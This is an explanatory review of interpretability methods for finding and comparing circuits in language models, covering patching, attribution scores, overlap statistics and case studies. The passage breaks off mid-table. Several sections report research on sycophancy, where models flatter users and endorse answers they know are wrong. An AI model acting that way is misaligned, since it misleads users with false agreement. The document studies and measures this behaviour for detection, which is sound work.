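# Shared and specialised components for related behaviours in language models

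## Components, circuits and the question of sharing

A large language model uses the same set of weights for every task, whether it is adding two numbers, translating French or writing a compliment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a model computes its answers, and they often ask how far two related behaviours rely on the same internal components.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 asks a model for its view. The model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18-12 = 5." The reply flatters the user and also states a falsehood. The researchers ruled out ignorance as an explanation in their experiments by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The example raises the question of whether the same parts of the network produce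 the compliment and the wrong answer.

A model's outputs alone can't show whether excessive agreement with a user and flattery of the user come from the same mechanism. Both count as sycophancy, but *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that either can occur without the other. One mechanism might still produce both, depending on the prompt, or two mechanisms might happen to be active at the same time. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model, and they first need to decide what counts as a part of it.

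### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. For one token, the stream after the last layer is

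$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_h a_h + \sum_\ell m_\ell$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_h$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$. The model converts this final vector into a score for every possible next token. The sum makes it meaningful to talk about one part's contribution, although each term depends on the terms that came before it.

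An attention head moves information between tokens. At token $i$ it adds

$$a_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

to the stream. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine which tokens $j$ the head draws on, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which training fixes, determine what it takes from them and how that lands in the stream. A head works in a small slice of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions. That is still room for many different messages, so one head can write quite different things on different prompts.

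An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. Each of its hidden units, called neurons, computes a single number from the stream, multiplies its own fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. A neuron can therefore change the stream only along one line, in either direction. This difference between heads and neurons matters later, when the same unit appears in two behaviours.

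*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines several models, including Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, 36 layers and a residual stream 2,560 numbers wide.

| Unit | Per layer | Whole model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention heads | 32 | 1,152 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 36 |
| Neurons | 9,728 | 350,208 |

A component is whichever of these units a researcher scores and compares. Heads and entire MLP blocks are whole components, and Qwen3-4B has 1,188 of them. The choice of unit can change whether two tasks appear to share components. For example, two tasks might both depend on the MLP block in layer 20 but use none of the same neurons inside it.

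Researchers usually draw the model as a graph. Each component is a node, and an edge runs from one node to another if the first's output can reach the second through the residual stream. Outputs stay in the stream, so a head in layer 3 has an edge to the MLP block of its own layer and to everything in layers 4 to 36. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and have no edges between them. Qwen3-4B has a little under 690,000 edges between whole heads and MLP blocks.

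### Circuits

Most of the edges between a model's nodes matter little to any one behaviour. A circuit is a small set of nodes, and the edges between them, that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) say that a circuit usually makes up no more than 5% of the model.

Subject-verb agreement illustrates how to test a circuit. After "The keys on the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The researcher first runs the model on a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and saves the internal activations. The researcher then runs it on the original prompt, replacing all activations outside the proposed circuit with the saved ones. If "are" is still more likely, the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. To show that the circuit is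 also necessary, the researcher disables it and checks that "are" is no longer more likely. Nobody can test every possible subgraph this way, so researchers start by ranking components by their estimated contribution, and comparisons between tasks often just count the components that the top-ranked sets share.

Both tests concern one task at a time, which Li and Subramani argue is a limitation. A circuit can pass both and still consist largely of components that every other task needs too. For example, disabling the parts of a model that process any English sentence will make it worse at arithmetic word problems, but this reveals little about how the model does arithmetic.

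### Features and superposition

Attention heads and MLP blocks are parts of a model's architecture, and there is no strong reason for them to correspond to units of meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain that they don't build circuits from these large components because they play many unrelated roles across the range of text a model handles. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

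The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were often active. They stored more when each feature was rarely active, although the stored features then interfered with each other somewhat.

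A small example shows why rarity helps. Five features are represented by five arrows of length 1, spaced equally around a circle, and each feature's reading is how far the current vector extends along its arrow. When one feature is on at full strength, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, and the two far arrows read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature. When two features that are not neighbours are both on at full strength, their arrows point in partly opposite directions, so both readings fall to 0.19 and the same step sets them to zero. The arrow between them reads 0.62 and stays positive, even though its feature is off. The scheme therefore works as long as two features seldom occur together, which is true of most pairs of topics in ordinary text.

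Li and Subramani note that if two tasks rely on different features inside the same head or MLP block, both will need that component. So a comparison of components will show an overlap even if the two computations are unrelated.

One response is to compare features directly, though any overlap found this way depends partly on the tool used to find the features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the model's activations. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of just a few of them, and researchers treat each direction as one feature. Researchers choose the length of the list, so Qwen3-4B has no fixed number of features, although it has a fixed number of heads (1,152). Ameisen and colleagues used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, which approximates what the MLP blocks add to the stream. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they trained versions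 with 300,000 to 30 million features. The approximation is rough. When their largest transcoder for a smaller, 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts, from which the researchers had removed the easiest cases.

In late 2026, researchers began to dispute openly how badly neurons need this treatment. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its founding evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Cammarata thinks it responds to a pointed V-shaped contour that the two share. The same article reports an estimate, from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, that nearly 90% of neurons have one main job when positive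 and negative activations are counted separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's standard for what counts as one meaning is too loose.

Other recent work tends to support Cammarata's view, though some of it comes from the same company. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, that short descriptions capture what neurons do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring features. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

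Even if all of this holds up, unrelated behaviours will still share components. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one intelligible function, adding the name "John" to the residual stream, that is used for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. An MLP block with thousands of neurons, each with one clear function, would still contribute to thousands of different tasks. The residual stream is crowded in any case, since Qwen3-4B has about 137 neurons for each of the stream's dimensions.

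### Four possible answers

Suppose researchers have found one circuit for the compliment and another for the wrong sum. The two circuits might be nearly identical, in which case a shared core of components produces both behaviours and something in the prompt determines which one appears. Or they might have almost nothing in common, and the model gives the compliment and the wrong sum in the same response only because the prompt activates both circuits.

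At first glance, a mixture seems more likely. Certain heads might detect that the user has expressed a view, which both behaviours would need, and other components would then supply the praise or the incorrect number. The circuits would have a shared core with specific additions. A component is specific if it belongs to one behaviour's circuit and is absent from the circuits it is compared with.

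A list of shared components can also mislead, because the same heads may carry different content in each behaviour. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) notes that a head shared by several tasks often produces a different output for each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen: the head may respond to different facts, or its output may affect later components differently. For example, Pandey (2026) reports in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that agreeing with a user's opinion draws on many of the same heads as agreeing with a user's factual error, but that the heads' outputs in the two cases are nearly perpendicular. A single neuron's output can vary much less, because it always lies along one line.

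Pandey adds that two behaviours can share components without sharing directions, and vice versa. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that praise and false agreement lie along nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, and that they could turn one up with little effect on the other. These results rule out a single sycophancy signal, but they don't show whether the flattering reply relies on two separate sets of heads or on one set that writes both signals.

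### What depends on the answer

In practice, it matters whether a finding about one behaviour carries over to another. Pandey trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect sycophancy, then applied them to true and false statements. On three models, the probes ranked a random pair of examples in the right order about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a fourth, smaller model, they did so 61% of the time. A safety team that had tested only one of the first three models would have overestimated how well the probes transfer on the fourth.

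Whether two behaviours share components is not a reliable guide to whether an edit aimed at one will disturb the other. Across twelve models, Pandey found that 40–87% of the top-ranked heads for sycophancy were also top-ranked for telling true statements from false ones. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its factual accuracy, which was 69% before and 70% after. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference and that the knowledge is elsewhere. The heads may also carry a signal about truth, with the model able to reach the same answer by other routes.

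In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct less sycophantic by adding a vector to its residual stream. The vector was the average difference between the model's activations when it disagreed and when it agreed. Adding it reduced the model's agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 20%. Sycophantic agreement and agreement with plain facts occupied largely distinct regions of activation space, but the vector pointed equally into both.

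## How components are ranked and their overlap is measured

To compare two behaviours, researchers usually rank the components involved in each and count how many top-ranked components the two have in common. More careful studies then disable some of those components to see what stops working. The choices made at each step can change the final figure a lot.

### Patching activations

For any prompt, a model does a lot of processing unrelated to the behaviour under study, such as joining word pieces into names and recognising that the text is English. Researchers filter this out by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in the detail the behaviour depends on. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard example, the clean prompt is something like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024),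 in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

Researchers next need a single number that measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. For IOI, the usual measure is the logit of "Mary" (the model's raw score for that token, before it computes probabilities) minus the logit of "John". Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a circuit that promotes names in general, cancels out. Some tasks have many right answers. For the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", Hanna and colleagues added the probabilities of all endings above 41 and subtracted the probabilities of the rest.

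In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations. They then run the clean prompt again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the corrupted run, and record the change in the measure:

$$S_c = M\big(x;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x')\big) - M(x)$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted prompt, $a_c$ the activation of component $c$, and $M$ the measure. If the logit difference falls from 3 to 1, the component's score is −2. Researchers average scores over many prompt pairs and usually rank components by absolute value, because components that push against the right answer are also part of the mechanism.

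Two studies that patch in opposite directions could rank the same heads very differently. Putting corrupted activations into the clean run finds components that are necessary for the answer, while putting clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are enough to restore it. If either of two heads can produce the answer without the other, corrupting just one changes nothing, so both score zero, but restoring just one brings the answer back, so both score highly.

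Scores also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed exact patching scores for the edges of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. They also found that the circuit changed with the strength of the corruption, so a ranking is specific to the prompt pairs used to compute it.

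### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every component and every prompt. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so scoring all of them on 1,000 prompts takes more than 32 million runs, and current models are far larger.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from calculus. The gradient of $M$ with respect to an activation is the rate at which $M$ changes when the activation changes slightly. If that rate held all the way from the clean activation to the corrupted one, the effect of patching would be the activation difference times the gradient:

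$$\hat S_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this score for every component at once. The version for edges, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient at the input of the receiving node.

The slope often changes between the clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the logit difference rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Actually patching the activation would lower the logit difference by 1. But the slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives the component a score of 0 and it drops out of the ranking.

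Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) to deal with this. It averages the gradient over several inputs that lie between the two prompts:

$$\hat S_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial a_c}$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the token embeddings (starting vectors) of the clean and corrupted prompts. They used $m = 5$. If the activation in the example moves evenly, it takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at two of these points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is −0.8, close to the true −1. Despite the name, researchers also use EAP-IG to score nodes. Li and Subramani apply it to heads, MLP blocks and single neurons.

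EAP-IG also works with measures on which plain attribution patching fails, such as KL divergence. KL divergence tracks how far the model's whole output distribution has moved, so it needs no list of right answers. It is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and plain attribution patching would score every component at zero.

EAP-IG can still give wrong scores because it weights every gradient equally, however far the activation moved in that step. If the activation in the example stayed at 0 for four of the five points and jumped to 2 at the last, the average slope would be 0.8 and the score −1.6, twice the earlier score for the same true effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that integrated gradients can rank components in the wrong order even when the output is just a sum of separate branches. Their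 alternative weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. When they redrew the prompts, its circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's.

All these methods also score components one at a time, so they can miss groups that matter only in combination. ACDC, a slower method, tests edges by direct intervention and removes them as it goes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with EAP-IG on five models. With the same number of edges, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the original accuracy on the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. A small top-k set from EAP-IG may therefore leave out much of what a task needs, and the missing components won't appear in a comparison of two such sets.

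### Counting what two sets share

The simplest way to get a top-k set is to average the scores over all prompts and keep the k highest-scoring components. Li and Subramani instead take the top 10% for each prompt and keep the components that recur in at least half of the prompts, so the size of the final set depends on how consistent the top components are across prompts.

If two sets of size $k$ share $s$ components, the overlap fraction is $f = s/k$. The Jaccard index divides by the number of components in either set:

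$$J = \frac{s}{2k - s} = \frac{f}{2 - f}$$

The Jaccard index is lower than the overlap fraction unless the sets are identical or disjoint. Two sets that share half their components have an overlap fraction of 0.50 and a Jaccard index of 0.33, and at 80% shared the figures are 0.80 and 0.67. A reader who compares one paper's overlap fraction with another's Jaccard index could wrongly conclude that the papers disagree. A difference in set size also limits the Jaccard index. If one circuit has 20 components and another has 100, the index can't exceed 0.20, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

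Both measures ignore order within the set and depend on where the researcher draws the line. Rank correlation avoids choosing a cutoff by comparing the full rankings. With $N$ components and no ties, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_c d_c^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference between component $c$'s ranks for the two tasks. Kendall's version takes every pair of components and subtracts the share of pairs that the two rankings order differently from the share that they order the same way. Both run from −1 to 1, with 0 expected for unrelated rankings.

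Rank correlation can be misleading because most components hardly matter to either task, and their order is largely noise. Hanna and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared the edge rankings from EAP and EAP-IG with the ranking from real activation patching. Plain EAP agreed better with it across all edges, but EAP-IG agreed better among the top 50 or so, which are the ones that end up in a small circuit.

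*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings from models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It uses both Kendall's correlation, which covers the full list, and rank-biased overlap, which gives most weight to the top. For edges, Qwen-2.5-3B had a slightly higher Kendall correlation than Llama-3.2-3B (0.70 against 0.66) but a much lower rank-biased overlap (0.53 against 0.83). Tuning had changed Qwen's most important edges more than Llama's, which Kendall's correlation alone did not show.

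None of these measures can correct for differences in how researchers found the sets. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the same year-completion task with two different settings for averaging scores and replacing activations. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, which means they shared three edges. The overlap between two tasks therefore can't be interpreted unless both circuits were found with identical settings. The scoring method matters too, because EAP-IG and relevance patching, a rival method, often pick different components.

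### Why beating chance is a weak test

Suppose two top-k sets are independent random draws from $N$ components. Each component in one set has a $k/N$ chance of being in the other, so the expected number shared is

$$k \times \frac{k}{N} = \frac{k^2}{N}$$

Writing $p = k/N$ for the fraction of the model in each set, the two sets share about $p^2N$ components, and about $2pN - p^2N$ are in at least one of them. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

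$$\frac{p^2N}{2pN - p^2N} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$ and $k = 100$, luck alone gives 10 shared components and a Jaccard index of 10/190, or about 0.05.

Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, proved a more general formula for ecologists testing whether two species occur in the same places more often than chance would predict. If the sets make up fractions $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the whole, the expected index is $p_Ap_B/(p_A+p_B-p_Ap_B)$, which is useful for circuits of different sizes. The proof assumes that each item enters each set independently, so for sets of exactly $k$ components the formula is a close approximation.

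| Share of components in each set | Overlap fraction by chance | Jaccard index by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.026 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.053 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.176 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.333 |

Chance overlap grows with the size of the sets, so an overlap figure is hard to interpret without $k$ and $N$. Some researchers therefore plot overlap across a range of $k$.

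Two sets of components can overlap far more than chance predicts and still be mostly different. If each set contains $k = 100$ of $N = 1{,}000$ components, two random sets would share 10 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.8. An overlap of 20 would be more than three standard deviations above that average, although 80% of each set would still be unshared. Even the weakest overlap between top-10 head sets that Pandere and colleagues tested had a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵.

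The larger problem is that random draws are a poor model of unrelated tasks, which may all need the same general-purpose components. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 components appear in every task's top 100, and each task's other 50 are drawn at random from the remaining 950. Two tasks with nothing else in common would then share about 53 components and have a Jaccard index of 0.36, nearly seven times the chance value. Li and Subramani's results resemble this example. They used EAP-IG to find circuits of whole components for six tasks, including addition and naming the right person in a sentence, and the circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

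A better floor for comparison is the overlap with an unrelated task, measured on the same model with the same method and set size. Hanna and colleagues studied nine tasks on GPT-2 small, and every pair had a node Jaccard index of at least about 0.25, so a related pair at 0.30 would be barely above the floor. For edges, most unrelated pairs fell between 0.05 and 0.15. The floor depends on what "unrelated" means, because two tasks can share a format or a vocabulary without sharing a computation. It helps to include a control task that has similar-looking prompts but requires something different. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) did this and found that the circuit for calculation did not closely resemble the circuit for SPELL, a task with similar inputs.

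Comparisons between tasks also need a ceiling, because even circuits found for the same task won't match perfectly when the prompts change. To estimate the ceiling, a researcher can split one task's data in two, find a circuit from each half and measure their overlap. In practice, researchers tend to use variants of this method. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. Méloux and colleagues made 100 datasets per task by drawing prompts with replacement, and found an average edge Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The mix of wordings in each sample also affects the ceiling, since a model may use several circuits for one task.

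This 0.56 is not comparable to Li and Subramani's 0.56, so the match does not show that different tasks are as alike as two samples of the same task. Méloux and colleagues compared edges (tens of thousands or more), while Li and Subramani compared whole components (a few hundred to about 1,200). The floor and ceiling have to be measured on the same units as the overlap. If they are 0.30 and 0.60, an overlap of 0.55 is nearly as high as the method can register and an overlap of 0.35 is barely above the floor, though both are far above the chance value of 0.05.

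### Testing by intervention

Early work on automatic circuit finding often judged a method by how well its circuits overlapped with circuits that people had already worked out. Hanna and colleagues showed in 2024 why this could mislead. They put a number on each circuit's sufficiency, which they called faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's score on the task's measure with the rest of the model corrupted, and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. Circuits from both EAP and EAP-IG had high node overlap with reference circuits from direct intervention, but EAP's were less faithful on several tasks.

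In the extreme case of subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until the researchers allowed 1,000 edges, partly because many of the heads in them had no incoming edges. The other methods gave a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task requires. Counting shared edges gives that edge the same weight as any other.

Cross-ablation tests sharing more directly, by disabling task B's components and measuring the damage to task A. Disabling any hundred components does some harm, so the test needs a control. Li and Subramani disable a random set from outside the circuit with as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the circuit, since losing an MLP block is usually far worse than losing a head. Pandere and colleagues found five heads in the base version of Gemma-3-4B that make it follow a false claim in the prompt over its own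 knowledge. Disabling those heads cut the rate at which it followed such claims by 83 percentage points. Their controls, matched by layer, were ten random sets of five heads from the same half of the network, and disabling one of these sets changed the rate by about zero on average.

Cross-ablation can also show whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani measure the damage to task A from disabling its own circuit, then subtract the average damage to A from disabling other tasks' circuits. A result near zero means that A depends on its own circuit no more than on other tasks' circuits. They also disable the shared core separately from the components found in only one circuit. If this split reflects how the model works, disabling the shared core should hurt both tasks, and disabling A's specific components should hurt mainly A.

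Disabling a component can mean setting its activation to zero or to its average over a set of prompts. Zero may be far from the component's normal values, so the model could break for reasons unrelated to the task. The choice seems to matter little for whole components, since Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops under the two methods. A harder problem is that other components can take over when one is disabled. Even if accuracy on a task holds up, as factual accuracy did in Pandey's experiment, the model may still normally use the disabled component for that task.

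To measure cross-task faithfulness, a researcher keeps task A's circuit, corrupts the rest of the model and runs task B. Hanna and colleagues did this for every pair of their nine tasks, using the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful to its own task. Node overlap predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.86, but most of that correlation came from pairs whose circuits were either very different or nearly the same. Overlap was a poor guide for the pairs in between, and a single overlap figure can't show that one circuit works better on the other's task than the reverse. For example, the circuit for naming a word's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.20 on categories, probably because the category circuit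 was much larger.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found much the same on newer models. They compared 136 pairs of circuits for variants of the same task, such as active and passive wordings. The median edge Jaccard index was 0.54 when both circuits worked on each other's variant, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Overlap was somewhat lower when neither circuit transferred, but it couldn't distinguish one-way from two-way transfer.

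Faithfulness scores become erratic when the full model's behaviour changes little, because the formula divides by that change. On one prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a 31-edge circuit's score was 0.27 away from the ideal value of 1, while a larger circuit's score was about 80 away. A faithful circuit may also contain more than one mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and that the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. They then ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of the two tasks and got a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its edges were in both single-task circuits, and 70% were in just one.

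## Copying, sequence and string-editing tasks

By 2023, researchers had worked out circuits for a handful of small tasks. If a model handled each task in a different way, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether the circuit for one task helps explain others, using two tasks that look quite different.

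### Two copying tasks in GPT-2 Medium

One task was IOI, the name-completion task from the previous section. In a typical prompt, Matthew and Robert had fun at school and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the answer is "Matthew". The other was Colored Objects. A prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, followed by a question about the pencil's colour. A solved question of the same kind comes first to show that the answer should be a colour.

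GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, ranked the right name above the other on every IOI prompt. On Colored Objects, its answer was always one of the three listed colours but was correct only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues found the two circuits using path patching, a refinement of activation patching. Path patching changes one head's output and lets the change reach only a chosen destination, while the other later heads keep their original activations. Researchers can then tell whether a head affects the answer directly or through later heads, which they can't do with activation patching. Merullo and colleagues first looked for heads that act directly on the logits, then for heads that act on those heads, and continued backwards through the model. They let the MLP blocks recompute freely, so the two circuits contain only heads.

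In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, a group of early heads detects that "Robert" occurs twice. Three inhibition heads read this information and write a signal to the residual stream at the last token. The signal makes the mover heads attend less to "Robert" and more to "Matthew", and they copy whatever they attend to into the output. One negative mover head lowers the logit of the token it attends to, which is the second "Robert". This head affected the logit difference more than any other head.

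In the Colored Objects circuit, largely the same early heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Three content gatherer heads then carry information about the question to the last token, and the mover heads use this information to attend to "blue" and copy it. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about chance for three colours. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end by copying, but IOI uses the repetition to rule a word out, while Colored Objects uses it to find the right one.

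Merullo and colleagues took the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching and found that the IOI and Colored Objects circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The 32 appears to count every head in either circuit: the 25 shared heads, three inhibition heads and a negative mover found only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers found only in the Colored Objects circuit. If so, the 78% is a Jaccard index, and the shared heads make up 86% of the IOI circuit and 89% of the Colored Objects circuit. Random sets of the same sizes would have a Jaccard index of about 0.04.

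The 78% figure depends on the researchers' choice of a 2% cutoff, which was the smallest that captured the heads they had identified for both tasks. In an appendix, they say that the field has no well-defined rule for deciding which components belong to a circuit, and that other analyses might give different numbers. They chose Colored Objects because it seemed to need a similar strategy to IOI, so 78% is not an estimate for a typical pair of tasks.

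They checked that the overlap was not automatic, using the year-completion task that Hanna and colleagues also studied. Its circuit in GPT-2 Medium had 18 components, of which four (22%) were also in the Colored Objects circuit and three (17%) were in the IOI circuit. These percentages are shares of the year-completion circuit alone. As shares of all components in either circuit, which is how the 78% was calculated, they would be roughly 10% and 7%. The shared components were three heads that match repeated patterns and one mover head, while MLP blocks did most of the number comparison.

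### Repairing one circuit with heads from the other

The inhibition heads were active in the Colored Objects task, but they attended to all the colour words, including the right answer. Replacing their outputs slightly improved the model's predictions. The negative mover attended almost entirely to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is inactive.

Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if the rest of the IOI circuit was in place, these four heads should help once their attention was redirected. They forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, "black" and "yellow" in the pencil example. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It reached 81.5% when they adjusted only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they adjusted only the negative mover.

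The researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, which makes the gain in accuracy less impressive. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong answers was bound to help. The 78.1% is therefore weak evidence on whether the tasks share a circuit.

The changes in the mover heads are better evidence. In IOI, the inhibition heads work by changing where the mover heads attend. If the same connections exist in Colored Objects, making the inhibition heads attend to the wrong colours should reduce the mover heads' attention to those colours. That attention fell by 8.7% on average, while the mover heads' attention to the right colour held steady or rose and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The heads whose contribution changed most tended to be those that path patching had already identified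 as movers (a Spearman correlation of 0.69). One inhibition head also affects the logits directly, but too weakly to explain the improvement.

An overlap count can't provide this kind of evidence, because the shared heads may be the general-purpose ones that Li and Subramani describe. The repair tested a prediction from a different task about how some heads affect others, and that prediction could have failed. It also showed that the inhibition heads' connection to the mover heads works in Colored Objects and only lacks a useful input, even though these heads count as a difference between the circuits in the 78% figure. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the content gatherers act too late in the network for the inhibition heads to use their output.

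*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024), a follow-up on GPT-2 Small, helps explain why this step is so reusable. It found that each inhibition head influences a mover head mainly through one or two directions in the residual stream. The signal encodes whether to avoid the first or second name, regardless of what the names are. Moving a head's output along one such direction switched which name the mover head avoided. Editing the same mechanism often raised accuracy by over 20% on a list-recall task.

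Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on IOI with the top ten for Colored Objects. The two sets shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But five of GPT-2 XL's top ten IOI heads did the same job on Colored Objects, though they didn't rank in the top ten there. Four of these heads copied tokens and one demoted them. A larger model has more heads that can do each step, so two tasks can use the same method but rely most on different heads.

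### Continuing a sequence

Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, compared tasks that are much more alike: continuing a series of numerals, number words or months. Their prompts put each series into the same sentence templates, such as one listing people born in February, March and April. They worked mainly on GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. Starting from the whole model, they removed components one at a time and kept a component only if removing it pushed the score below 80% of the full model's.

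The three circuits contained 23 different heads, and eight heads were in all three. Four of the eight were especially important, and removing any one of them cut the score on every task by 28–79%. One of these heads links neighbouring members of an ordered series, another carries information about the series to the last token, and a third promotes the next item. The MLP block in layer 9 seems to be mainly responsible for finding that item. When the researchers decoded the residual stream after each layer, the top prediction usually changed at that block from the last item in the prompt to the next item in the series.

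The fourth important head detects repeated tokens. It probably mattered because the prompts repeated phrases such as "born in", not because the tasks involve sequences. Part of a shared core can therefore come from the prompt format, even when the tasks are related.

Lan and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model disabled. The scores below are percentages of the full model's logit difference. They can exceed 100% because a circuit may leave out heads that reduce that difference.

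| Circuit kept | Numerals | Number words | Months |
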